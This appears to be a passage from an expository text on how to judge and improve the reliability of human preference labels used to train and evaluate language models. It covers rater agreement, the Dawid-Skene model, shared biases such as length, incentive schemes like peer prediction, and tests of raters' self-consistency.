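People who judge independently rarely agree by accident. In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence in language models, three raters each chose one of four labels for every item, and all three agreed on 39.18 per cent of items. If they had guessed, they would have agreed on only 6.25 per cent, since the second and third raters would each have had a one-in-four chance of matching the first. Chance agreement would be higher if the raters seldom used some of the labels, but even three people guessing between only two labels would agree just 25 per cent of the time. Something must therefore have led the raters to the same label, and often the most natural explanation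 is that one answer was better.

Agreement between raters is stronger evidence that they are right when there are more possible wrong answers. If three people separately multiply 17 by 24 and all get 408, they are almost certainly right, because mistakes would probably have led them to different numbers. But a rater choosing between two answers can give only one wrong label, so everyone who gets that pair wrong agrees.

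Agreement on a preference label is good evidence when raters work alone and nothing irrelevant biases them all toward the same answer. The second condition is plausible if one of two condolence letters gets the dead man's name wrong. It is much less plausible if the letters differ mainly in length or layout, which many raters may misjudge in the same way. Agreement between different kinds of people is stronger evidence than the same amount of agreement within one group, because they are less likely to share a mistake. SummEval's experts and crowdworkers did not agree with each other. If they had, that would have been much better evidence than the agreement within either panel.

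For some questions, agreement between raters is part of what makes an answer correct, as well as evidence for it. If a company wants to know which of two logos the public prefers, and most of a fair sample choose the first, that largely settles the question. The same is partly true of whether a sentence sounds natural in English or a reply sounds rude, because a community's shared habits help determine what counts as natural or rude.

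This defence works only if the raters belong to the relevant public and report their own reactions. A contractor who judges a condolence letter is guessing how a stranger will feel, and a hundred contractors can all guess wrong. The defence also doesn't help if the standard is informed preference. A thousand would-be bakers might stop reading review B before the part about the rent, and then agree that review A is better without knowing what they had missed.

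Where the defence works, the developer has no reason to want high agreement. If the public is evenly split between two logos, an evenly split sample measures the public's preference perfectly, but the kappa between pairs of raters will be about zero. Harvey and colleagues also note that agreement isn't necessarily meaningful when the task is to record preferences.

### What disagreement can reveal

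Dennis Reidsma and Jean Carletta showed in 2008 that machine learning can work with quite unreliable labels if the disagreements look like random noise. Systematic disagreements, however, can do harm even when kappa is 0.8, a level that many researchers in computational linguistics have treated as a guarantee that labels are good enough to use.

Suppose one rater is always right and another gets ten labels in a hundred wrong. Their agreement is 90 per cent whether the ten errors are scattered or all involve answers with bullet points. But only the bullet-point errors follow a rule that a model can learn. If the same rater also labels the test data, learning the rule will raise the model's score. Reidsma and Carletta therefore advised researchers to look for patterns in the disagreements as well as counting them.

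Barbara Plank went further in a 2022 paper on what she calls human label variation, arguing that researchers shouldn't automatically treat differences between raters as noise to remove. Raters may differ because an item is ambiguous, because several answers are acceptable, or because people have different views. A majority vote erases these differences. If 55 per cent of raters prefer short condolence letters and 45 per cent prefer fuller ones, the majority label records only that short letters are better. This is a good reason to keep individual labels, but not to trust all of them, since some raters misread the question. In HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues tried to allow for both real disagreement and mistakes by tolerating differences of up to two points and discarding larger ones.

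Most public datasets no longer contain the information needed to check whether a different group of raters would have preferred the other answer, so an outside researcher would usually have to hire new raters to find out. Narayanan audited 13 collections that researchers use to check AI judges and found that only SummEval allowed a comparison of two groups of raters on each item. HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 include only the three labels closest to each other out of up to five, which makes their raters look more reliable than they were.

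## Estimating rater error without an answer key

Agreement between two raters sets only loose limits on how often they are wrong. Adding a third rater can make it possible to calculate each rater's exact accuracy if we assume that raters make mistakes independently of one another, but that assumption is often false.

Medicine needed such a method long before AI developers did, because doctors often can't be certain whether a patient has a disease. In a review of the problem, Walter and Irwig cited a finding that about a third of medical articles evaluating a diagnostic test used no well-defined gold standard. They also warned against assuming that a senior doctor is always right, because this biases the error rates estimated for everyone else.

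### The Dawid-Skene model

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates from patient records when nobody knows the true answers. Their model supposes that every item has one true answer and that every rater has fixed error rates. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Guess the true answer to each item, for instance by majority vote.
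2. Treat the guesses as true and work out how often each rater errs.
3. Use those error rates to recalculate how probable each answer is, so that accurate raters count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl look at the same pairs of answers and say whether the left one is better. Judged by what people want, the left answer is better in half the pairs, and Ana is right 90 per cent of the time, Ben 80 and Carl 70. Their errors are independent. The developer knows none of these accuracies. In a typical hundred pairs, all three agree on 51, Ana alone disagrees on 11, Ben alone on 15 and Carl alone on 23.

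If the majority is always right, Ana is correct on 89 pairs, Ben on 85 and Carl on 77. This overestimates Ben and Carl, because each rater's vote helps to decide the majority. In step 3, Ana's vote gains weight, and the estimated chance that the majority is right when she disagrees with both of the others drops to 70 per cent. The next accuracy estimates are about 88, 82 and 72 per cent, and after many more rounds they settle at 90, 80 and 70. Dawid and Skene called the algorithm "slow but sure". By the end, Ana's vote counts almost as much as Ben's and Carl's combined, because she is right in 49 per cent of the cases where she disagrees with both.

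Algebra is quicker in a case this simple. Ana and Ben agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The same calculation gives 0.66 for Ana and Carl, and 0.62 for Ben and Carl.

To work backwards, let a be twice Ana's accuracy minus one, so that a is 0 if she guesses and 1 if she is always right. Define b and c in the same way for Ben and Carl. Twice a pair's agreement rate minus one (which is kappa for labels like these) then equals the product of their two numbers:

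ab = 0.48, ac = 0.32, bc = 0.24

So a² = 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64, which gives a = 0.8, b = 0.6 and c = 0.4. The developer has therefore found the accuracies to be 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 without an answer key.

But −0.8 squared is also 0.64. If a is −0.8, then b is −0.6 and c is −0.4, and the accuracies are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. This mirror solution predicts exactly the same labels, but every true answer is the opposite of what the developer thought, and the raters are usually wrong. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, deal with the ambiguity by specifying a "label orientation", for instance by assuming that one chosen rater says yes more often when the true answer is yes. This assumption is mild for most tasks, but it concerns whether raters can tell good answers from bad ones, and it can't come from the labels.

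The full model allows more than two possible answers, and different error rates for each true answer. A rater might almost never miss a harmful reply but often object to harmless ones. Ibrahim and Fu (2021) say in *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* that researchers used the model for decades before they established when its parameters can be determined from the data. In *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to determine them using only how often pairs of raters give each combination of labels. Their method works if at least one rater is well trained, even if the developer doesn't know which one. They call the independence assumption debatable but say the model has proved very useful in practice.

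The algorithm is good at finding raters who aren't trying. Cox (2026) interviewed a contractor for various AI companies who sometimes chose at random and sometimes deliberately picked the worst answer (*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, a report for the news site 404 Media). If most other raters are reasonably accurate and independent, the algorithm will estimate such a person's accuracy at around or below 50 per cent and ignore their labels or even reverse them.

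### Three raters who follow length

Now suppose that Ana, Ben and Carl don't judge the content. Ana picks the longer answer 90 per cent of the time, Ben 80 per cent and Carl 70 per cent, each independently of the others. People want the longer answer in 60 per cent of pairs.

The labels look exactly as they did before. All three raters agree on 51 pairs in a hundred, and the agreement rates are again 74, 66 and 62 per cent. The model therefore still gives accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, but these are now the rates at which the raters follow length. By the standard of what people want, Ana is right when she follows length and length is a good guide, or when she departs from it and length is a bad guide:

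0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58

Ben's accuracy is 0.56 and Carl's is 0.54, so all three do little better than a coin.

The failed assumption is that errors are independent given the truth. If Ana and Ben had accuracies of 0.58 and 0.56 and independent errors, they would agree on only 51 per cent of pairs. They agree on 74 per cent because length misleads them on the same pairs. The developer can't check for this without knowing which labels are errors. Any cue that several raters respond to, such as flattery, could have the same effect.

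Adding raters would make the estimates look better without improving the labels. A thousand raters like Ana would together identify the longer answer almost perfectly, so the model would assign their combined verdicts a probability close to 1, yet 40 per cent of those verdicts would be wrong. Chang and Zhang (*Multi-Agent Screening*, 2026) prove a general version of this for AI agents that all rely on the same representation of an item. However many agents vote, their combined error can't fall below a fixed floor, and no statistic of their outputs can distinguish a correct consensus from a mistaken one. The proof doesn't depend on the agents being AI systems, so it applies equally to people who all respond to length.

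Agreement rates can sometimes reveal that raters share a cue. With three raters, the simple model has three agreement rates and three unknown accuracies, so it can fit those rates even if its assumptions are wrong. Suppose instead that there are five raters. Three follow length 90 per cent of the time, while the other two, Dev and Ella, pick what people want 90 per cent of the time. Two raters who judge the same way agree on 82 per cent of pairs, and two who judge differently agree on 56 per cent. Using the agreement rates of the three who follow length, the developer would estimate that those three are 90 per cent accurate and that Dev and Ella are only 58 per cent accurate. The model then predicts that Dev and Ella agree with each other on about 51 per cent of pairs, but they agree on 82 per cent, so the model is wrong.

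The developer now knows that the raters are responding to two different things. The labels still don't show which one people want, and an algorithm that starts from a majority vote will tend to return the larger group's answer. Some newer models include a shared confounder, such as length, alongside quality. Chang and Zhang point out that these models need further assumptions, or rules of thumb, to identify which factor is quality.

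### Raters who ask a chatbot

Raters could also share errors because they ask the same chatbot. Cox found that contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models have lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. One contractor said that people use AI "all the time" and that many among the thousands of workers had been caught. The rules forbid it, and Mercor, which supplies some of the contractors, says it removes anyone it confirms has broken them. Reviewers are not allowed to use AI detectors, which an internal document calls unreliable, so they look for signs such as repetitive words and very fast work.

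This shows that the practice exists, but Cox doesn't say how common it is. The report also doesn't show how often an AI system decided which answer was better, rather than helping a contractor write up reasons for a choice. It therefore can't establish that AI use has distorted preference labels.

The size of any distortion would depend heavily on how common the practice is. Suppose every rater's own judgement is right 70 per cent of the time, and a chatbot is equally accurate and gives every rater the same verdict on a given item. If raters independently use it for 30 per cent of their labels, the Dawid-Skene model will estimate their accuracy at 74 per cent. If they use it for 60 per cent, the estimate rises to 84 per cent, although the labels are no more accurate. The estimate would change little if only a few raters cheated this way.

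### Two tests in two populations

*Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) shows how to estimate error rates with only two tests, if researchers give both tests to people from two populations and the disease is more common in one of them. Each population provides three numbers: how often the first test is positive, how often the second is, and how often both are. The two populations therefore provide six numbers for estimating six unknowns, which are two error rates for each test and the share of people with the disease in each population. The method assumes that the tests err independently and that their error rates are the same in both populations.

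A developer could use the same design to compare a new model with an old one. Suppose Ana and Ben, again judging by content, compare the two models' poems and maths solutions.

| | New model really better | Ana picks new | Ben picks new | Both pick new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 50% | 50% | 50% | 37% |
| Maths | 80% | 74% | 68% | 58% |

The developer sees every column except "New model really better". Ana picks the new model 24 points more often in maths than in poetry, and Ben picks it 18 points more often. If their error rates don't change between tasks, both increases must come from the new model being better more often in maths, so a real difference shifts Ana's choices a third more than Ben's. The developer can then use how often they both pick the new model to find the only solution, apart from its mirror image. The new model is better in 50 per cent of poems and 80 per cent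 of maths problems, Ana is right 90 per cent of the time, and Ben is right 80 per cent of the time.

Hanada and Futami use this design with an AI model's own predictions, putting low-scoring items in one group and high-scoring items in the other. They prove that the six numbers determine the six unknowns once the orientation is fixed, provided that the groups really differ. A developer could easily break this condition by shuffling the answers in the interface and recording only whether a rater chose the left or right one, because the left answer would then be better half the time in both groups.

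Equal error rates are also implausible here, because most people find it easier to spot a wrong sum than a weak poem. The design doesn't protect against both raters relying on the same cue, either. If Ana and Ben favor longer responses, and the new model's solutions are longer more often than its poems are, the developer will precisely measure how well they detect length instead of quality.

Medical statisticians came to distrust such estimates. In *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models for Estimating Diagnostic Error without a Gold Standard* (2004), Paul Albert and Lori Dodd showed that the estimated error rates are biased when a model makes wrong assumptions about how the tests' errors depend on one another. A more complicated model doesn't necessarily help, because with only a few tests, models that assume different kinds of dependence can fit the data about equally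 well but imply different accuracies. In 2008, they found that checking a subset of patients against a gold standard makes it easier to choose between the models.

Bruce Spencer noted in 2012 that tests' true error rates, when they can be checked, are often larger than these models estimate. He worked out conditions under which the models make tests look too accurate.

### How large the overstatement can be

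Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, supply data that make it possible to see this in a real case. Three language models labelled 1,000 responses as toxic or not, and experts settled the correct label for each one. Chen and colleagues publish how often each combination of labels occurred. Fitting the Dawid-Skene model to those combinations, without the experts' labels, gives these estimates:

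| | Dawid-Skene estimate | Measured against experts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of GPT-4 | 92% | 82% |
| Accuracy of GPT-4 Turbo | 89% | 73% |
| Accuracy of Claude-2 | 66% | 53% |
| Share of responses that are toxic | 51% | 65% |

The estimates reproduce the published combinations almost exactly, but they are too high for all three models. The models' errors were far from independent. All three missed the same 14.2 per cent of the toxic responses, compared with about 4.5 per cent if their errors had been independent. They also all wrongly flagged the same 4.3 per cent of the harmless responses, compared with an expected 0.3 per cent.

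Human raters may share fewer errors than language models, which often learn from the same text. The estimates also ranked the three models correctly, so they would have been a fair guide for choosing a model, but not for deciding how much to trust it.

### What remains without independence

Chen and colleagues prove that if errors can depend on one another in any way, and nobody has outside information, any share of toxic responses from 0 to 100 per cent is consistent with the labels. This is because the labels might be unrelated to toxicity. Assuming that toxic responses attract at least as many flags as harmless ones doesn't help, since the numbers could still be equal.

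An outside check helps to narrow the possible share of toxic responses. GPT-4 flagged 56.2 per cent of the responses. Suppose a comparison with experts shows that it catches at least 79.5 per cent of toxic responses and wrongly flags at most 12.9 per cent of harmless ones. Then no more than 0.562/0.795, or 70.7 per cent, of the responses can be toxic, because otherwise GPT-4 would have flagged more. At least 49.7 per cent must be toxic, because otherwise GPT-4 would have flagged fewer, even if it caught every toxic response and wrongly flagged 12.9 per cent of the harmless ones. The experts' figure of 65 per cent lies between these limits.

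This range depends only on GPT-4's own error rates, so it holds however closely the three models' errors are related. Chen and colleagues widen it to between 47 and 74 per cent to allow for the limited number of responses that the experts checked. They also show that the original range would have been 35 to 73 per cent if the researchers had stored only the number of flags for each response, and not which model raised them.

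The same approach gives limits for Ana, Ben and Carl. They split on 49 of every hundred pairs, and each time one or two of them must be wrong. Where they agree, all three may be right or all three may be wrong. Their average accuracy could be anything from 16.3 to 83.7 per cent, a range that allows for their judging content or following length. If the developer checked Ana's labels and found her right 58 per cent of the time, Ben's accuracy would have to be between 32 and 84 per cent, because he disagrees with her on 26 per cent of pairs. That range isn't very informative, but a cue the raters share can't make it wrong, as it could an estimate of exactly 80 per cent.

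### Reliability estimates in preference training

Developers can use these estimates to decide how much each label should count. Huang, Zong and colleagues describe one such method in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper. The method estimates how reliable each rater is, infers a hidden true label for each pair, and gives pairs on which raters agree strongly more influence in training. They report better results on alignment benchmarks than widely used forms of RLHF. *Users as Annotators* takes a similar approach by inferring how attentive each user is.

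This should help when most errors come from carelessness, but it would do almost nothing about the raters who judge by length. Ana's labels are right 58 per cent of the time, and the labels that she, Ben and Carl all agree on are right only 60 per cent of the time.

The hidden true label also has no clear meaning when people want different things. Imagine that 70 per cent of raters always prefer short condolence letters and the other 30 per cent always prefer long ones. If a standard Dawid-Skene algorithm starts from the majority vote, it estimates an accuracy of 100 per cent for raters in the larger group and zero for those in the smaller group. It then treats a minority rater's vote for the long letter as further evidence that the short letter is better. That would be right if the rater were deliberately giving wrong answers, but these raters are accurately reporting what they like. Huang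 and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks are subjective and that people have different standards, yet their method still estimates a single underlying preference for each pair.

### Paying for agreement

Statistical models work with labels already collected, but a company can also try to get better labels by changing how it pays raters. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who either consider a pair carefully or choose at random. The company can't observe their effort directly and usually has no true label to check against, so it bases their pay partly on how consistent their answers are. The paper compares two contracts with an ideal in which the company can see how carefully people work. If the company monitors a hundred times as many labels, the shortfall from that ideal becomes about a hundred times smaller when pay rises steadily with measured quality,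 but only a little more than ten times smaller when raters receive a single bonus for passing a threshold. Both contracts would reward Ana for choosing by length, because she does so consistently.

Peer prediction pays raters according to how well their answers predict other people's. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced the method in 2005. The simplest version would pay two raters whenever they agree, but then both could click "left" every time and collect the full amount. Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a remedy in 2013, which is to subtract how often the raters' answers match on *different* items:

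payment = agreement on the same item − agreement on different items

At £1 per unit, Ana and Ben earn an average of 24p if they read carefully, because they agree on 74 per cent of shared pairs and match on 50 per cent of unrelated ones. They earn nothing if they both always click "left", because they then match on 100 per cent of both, and nothing on average if they click at random. If they both always pick the longer answer, they earn an average of 50p, more than twice what they earn by reading carefully, for less work. This is because they agree on every shared pair but match on only half of the unrelated ones, since the interface shuffles the answers.

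They needn't conspire to do this. A rater who notices that colleagues tend to prefer long answers has a financial reason to join them.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec proposed a different scheme in 2004, which he called the Bayesian truth serum. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. The score is

score = ln(x_k/y_k) + α × Σ_j x_j × ln(p_j/x_j)

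Here k is the answer the person gave, x_j is the share of people who gave answer j, y_j is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and p_j is the person's own prediction. The positive number α sets how much the prediction counts. The first term rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The second is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other.

Suppose a developer asks would-be bakers whether they prefer blunt or warm reviews of their business plans. Forty per cent say blunt, but the average prediction was that 25 per cent would. Everyone who said blunt gets ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47, from the first term. If the average prediction for warm was 75 per cent, those who said warm get ln(0.60/0.75), or −0.22. If α is 1, someone who predicted 30 per cent for blunt also loses 0.02 in the second term.

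This encourages honesty because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Someone who likes blunt reviews will expect them to be more popular than the average person predicts, and so will expect "blunt" to score well. Prelec proved that honest answers maximise the expected score if everyone else is honest and the group is large. The proof also assumes that members start with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed and update those beliefs in the same way based on their own opinion.

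An honest rating can still be inaccurate. The woman who stopped reading before her review got to the missing rent really did prefer the warm review, and her best strategy would be to report that. Paying her under Prelec's scheme might stop her from clicking carelessly or saying what she thinks the developer wants to hear, but it gives her no reason to think she has missed something.

### The surprisingly popular answer

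Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy used the same kind of prediction in 2017 to look for correct answers rather than honest ones. They asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many said yes because it is a large, famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg.

Suppose 60 per cent of people say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and they predict that 90 per cent will say yes. The other 40 per cent say no, but they know the mistake is easy to make, so they predict that 70 per cent will say yes. The average prediction is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 70 = 82 per cent for yes, and so 18 per cent for no. Because 40 per cent actually said no, "no" is the surprisingly popular answer, and the rule picks it even though most people said yes. In tests that included trivia, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the rule made about a fifth fewer errors than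 majority voting.

Asking raters to predict each other's choices could help with some shared errors, because the predictions contain information that the labels do not. If a minority of raters notice that a long answer is mostly padding, and expect others to miss this, their choice may be "surprisingly popular", meaning more popular than raters predicted overall. But the rule works only if some raters notice the error. For example, if no rater clicks the links in an answer, nobody will predict that others have missed a dead one.

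The rule also assumes that there is a correct answer. If people underestimate how many others like short condolence letters, short letters will be surprisingly popular even when most people prefer long ones. This result would show only that people had misjudged one another's tastes.

### Checking a few labels

Alice Gao, James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown compared peer prediction with checks by a trusted evaluator, who can check only a limited number of items, in a 2016 paper subtitled *Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse*. They showed that whenever raters can coordinate on something easy to observe, such as length, they can get paid under peer prediction without judging the items properly. The simplest way to use the evaluator is to pay raters for matching the evaluator's verdict on checked items and a flat rate on the rest. Gao and colleagues proved that this gives stronger incentives,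 with fewer checks, than adding the evaluator's checks to a large class of peer-prediction schemes.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that reading a pair carefully costs a rater effort worth 10p. Raters who read carefully match the evaluator 80 per cent of the time, while those who pick the longer answer match 60 per cent of the time. If the bonus for matching is £5, then whatever the other raters do, the expected gain from reading covers the effort once the developer checks one pair in ten, since 0.1 × £5 × 0.2 = 10p.

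Now suppose the developer also uses peer prediction on the unchecked pairs, at 50p a unit, and everyone else picks the longer answer. A careful reader matches the others on only 56 per cent of pairs, so they lose 22p on each unchecked pair by not copying the others. The developer now has to check about 26 per cent of pairs to make reading worthwhile, because the checks have to make up for that loss as well as the effort of reading.

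Random checks also show how often raters are wrong, without assuming independence. Chang and Zhang describe an imaginary conference where AI reviewers have passed over 800 of 1,000 submissions. Experts would need to read 192 of the 800, chosen at random, to estimate how many acceptable papers the reviewers missed, to within 50 and with 95 per cent confidence. The required sample size doesn't depend on the number of AI reviewers.

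All of this requires an evaluator whose verdicts are worth matching. Programs that can be tested are easy to check this way. For a condolence letter, the best evaluator would be the bereaved colleague, whom the developer can't ask. The developer's own staff could check the ratings instead, but if they also prefer long letters, raters will be paid for preferring them.

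## Testing a rater's answers against each other

A developer with no trusted evaluator can still find errors in preference labels by asking a rater the same question twice, perhaps in a slightly different form, and counting how often the answers conflict. When two answers conflict, at least one of them is wrong.

### Reversing the order

Suppose Sam compares 100 pairs of answers, does other work, and then compares the same pairs again with the answers in each pair swapped. On 88 pairs he picks the same answer both times. On the other 12 he picks whichever answer comes first, so his two labels contradict each other. If he really prefers one answer in each of those pairs, and the order doesn't affect which is better, then one of the two labels must be wrong. The developer can therefore conclude, without judging which answers are good, that at least 12 of Sam's 200 labels are errors.

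Both conditions can fail. If Sam has no preference between the answers in those 12 pairs, all 24 labels record a preference he doesn't have. Order can also change which answer he actually prefers. If two answers tell the same joke, for example, he finds it funnier in the one he reads first.

Twelve is only the minimum number of errors. On each of the other 88 pairs, Sam's two labels are either both right or both wrong, so the total could be anything from 12 to 188. The test also misses some guesses. If Sam tossed a coin whenever he couldn't decide, about half of those pairs would get consistent labels by chance, so 12 conflicts would suggest about 24 undecided pairs. But he would then pick the second answer twice about as often as the first answer twice. Since all 12 conflicts favour the first answer, a habit of choosing the first answer is the better explanation.

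A rater who always picks the longer answer would never contradict herself when the order is reversed, because she picks that answer wherever it appears. If people want the longer answer in 60 of the 100 pairs, 80 of her 200 labels are wrong, and the test finds none of them because reversing the order exposes only errors that depend on order. Repeating a question after a few days can expose errors from mood or tiredness, and rewording it can expose errors from phrasing. To catch this rater, the developer would have to shorten the long answers and then argue that the cuts removed nothing of value.

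### Repeating the question

Repeated questions can also show how much of the disagreement between raters is lasting. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, Saravanan and colleagues had ten people judge the same pairs twice, three days apart. Raters who had called an answer "much better" picked the same side again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9 per cent), compared with 17 of 29 (58.6 per cent) for those who had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, the gap could be chance. It is more surprising that about a quarter of the strong preferences didn't repeat, although some of those raters may have moved to "about the same" rather than to the other answer.

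Raters are more consistent on some questions. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then scored some pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed. No score moved by more than one point. Allowing a one-point change is lenient on a five-point scale, and the raters were judging similarity, not preference, but the result suggests that raters don't contradict themselves on every kind of question.

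*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) uses a method from research on choice blindness, in which an experimenter secretly replaces what someone chose with what they rejected. Raters did not notice that their preferences had been swapped. A rater asked to confirm an old label may therefore agree with a choice they never made, so a repeat test should hide the earlier answer.

### Why people's answers change

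Ghafouri and colleagues connect such conflicts to sixty years of research on surveys and decisions. In the earliest study they discuss, from 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse analysed interviews in which the same Americans had answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many gave different answers each time. Their 1956 answers predicted their 1958 and 1960 answers about equally well. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the 1956 answers should have predicted the 1958 answers better. On one question, about leaving electric power and housing to private business, the results looked as if a minority held firm views and everyone else answered at random.

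Converse used the term non-attitudes for answers people give to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant when they have no opinion to report. Christopher Achen argued instead in 1975 that vague questions caused much of the instability in people's answers and that their underlying views were quite stable. Both accounts predict that answers will change when a question is repeated, so a repeat test alone can't show whether the rater or the question is at fault.

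Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found a different kind of conflict in 1971, using pairs of bets such as this one:

- The safe bet offers a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1.
- The long shot offers a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2.

The safe bet is worth $3.95 on average and the long shot $3.94. Many people chose the safe bet but set a higher minimum selling price for the long shot. Suppose Dana chooses the safe bet, then sets a minimum price of $3.80 for it and $5 for the long shot. By her own prices, the long shot is worth $5 to her and the safe bet only $3.80. She would surely rather have $5 than $3.80, so either her choice or one of her prices must be wrong.

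In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 127 of 173 participants reversed their preference in this way on every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. A common explanation is that people naming a price start from the largest prize, $16, and don't lower it enough. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to explain the effect away, partly by using real money, but it persisted.

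Dana could pass a repeat test on both tasks by choosing the safe bet every time and asking more for the long shot every time. The conflict appears only when someone compares her choices with her prices. The same could happen with preference labels, since some developers collect choices and others collect scores. A rater might choose a short condolence letter over a long one but give the long one a higher score for helpfulness.

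Slovic concluded in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often form a preference while answering instead of recalling one they already have. The political scientist John Zaller had proposed a similar model in 1992, in which a person holds many considerations about an issue and answers from whichever ones come to mind. A rater may choose the short condolence letter after reading a dull report, but might choose the long one after a call from a grieving friend. Unlike someone with a non-attitude, this rater has a real preference each time, but it depends on what they were thinking about.

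If Slovic is right, two conflicting labels can both be correct, because each may report what the rater preferred at the time. But at most one can match a settled preference, and neither does if the rater has none. Either way, the developer learns that the labels are a poor guide to what this rater will want later.

### Conflicts in two public datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for conflicts in datasets that researchers had collected for other purposes. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with 21 language models, often about values or controversial subjects. Participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a score from 1 to 100, which participants did not see. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate how harmful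 150 requests to an AI assistant were, from 0 to 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues found similar items using a model that represents each text's meaning as a list of numbers. They measured how closely two lists pointed in the same direction, with 1 meaning identical directions. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same request twice. They counted a pair as inconsistent if one person's two ratings were at least 15 points apart, roughly one standard deviation of the differences in each person's ratings. By this measure, 19.9 per cent of the candidate pairs in PRISM and 35.7 per cent of those in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

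These percentages overstate how often people contradicted themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues report 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM. The prompts were identical in 135 of them, but the answers were identical in only 65. In the other 71, the person was rating different answers, and giving a good answer 80 and a poor one 40 is what the task requires. An appendix gives a much higher rate for PRISM at the same similarity threshold, 54.9 per cent of 43,933 pairs. If the pairs in this larger pool were matched by prompt alone, they would include many ratings of different models' replies to the same prompt.

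PluriHarms has a similar problem. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each request, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and their final set could include two versions of the same request. Two similar requests may therefore differ in harmfulness by design. For example, one asks how a middle school records and shares grades, while another asks what personal details it keeps about its pupils. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves judged the second more harmful. After examining the PluriHarms pairs more closely, they treated 106 of the differences as correct responses to the requests, but nearly all of these are also among the 240 inconsistencies behind the 35.7 per cent figure.

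### Forty-four conflicts over identical answers

The clearest conflicts in PRISM are 44 pairs in which one person gave different ratings to the same answer, from the same model, to the same prompt. The ratings differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. Ghafouri and colleagues classified each pair by its type of content, whether the answer was clearly good or bad, and whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about it.

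| Classification | Cases | Example | Ratings by one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply to whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that only repeats the user's words | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that no good person leads an insurrection | 63 and 85 |

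A measurement artefact is a rating that reflects a problem with the task, such as the rater misreading the answer. The neutral reply about West could seem balanced one day and evasive another, so Ghafouri and colleagues inferred that the rater had constructed a preference each time.

All 44 cases are real conflicts, but they can't show how common conflicts are. Ghafouri and colleagues selected these cases because the ratings differed, and don't say how many identical answers received similar ratings. The 44 could therefore be most of the repeats or a tiny fraction of them.

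The categories also depend on judgement. Ghafouri and colleagues used the type of content to help decide which category a conflict belonged to. This explains much of why all 18 conflicts over greetings and other generic content were classed as non-attitudes, a result they see as evidence that their categories capture something real. They acknowledge that nobody can observe what the raters were thinking, and that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference could produce the same ratings.

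Some raters may also have scored the same answer differently because they were comparing it with different alternatives. PRISM showed people up to four answers to their opening message and two answers to each later one. A rater who uses the slider to compare answers might give a plain reply to "Hello" 100 next to three clumsy ones and 50 next to a warmer one. From the second message onwards, both answers came from the same model, so some identical answers may have appeared side by side. A rater who scored identical answers differently in that situation contradicted themselves, but not because their preference changed over time.

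### Rewording a request

The seven pairs of similar requests in PluriHarms provide a better test of wording. Ghafouri and colleagues judged the requests in three of these pairs equivalent, and counted a person's two ratings as inconsistent if they differed by more than 30 points. This happened in 47 of 281 cases (16.7 per cent). One person gave the maximum harm rating of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring its alarms. The same person gave 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power while suppressing its automatic shutdown.

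For the other four pairs, the researchers decided in advance which request was more harmful, using criteria such as how graphic it was. In 31 of 392 cases (7.9 per cent), raters scored the supposedly less harmful request as more harmful by over 15 points. One researcher made all these decisions, and some are open to doubt. In one supposedly equivalent pair, the first request asks how a security researcher would find weaknesses in an app "without exploiting them", and the second asks how a student of security testing would do it in "detailed steps". A rater could reasonably find the second more worrying, but a 100-point difference between the two reactor requests is much harder to defend.

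Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people, two of whom (about 13 per cent) gave inconsistent ratings to reworded requests.

### Whether inattention explains the conflicts

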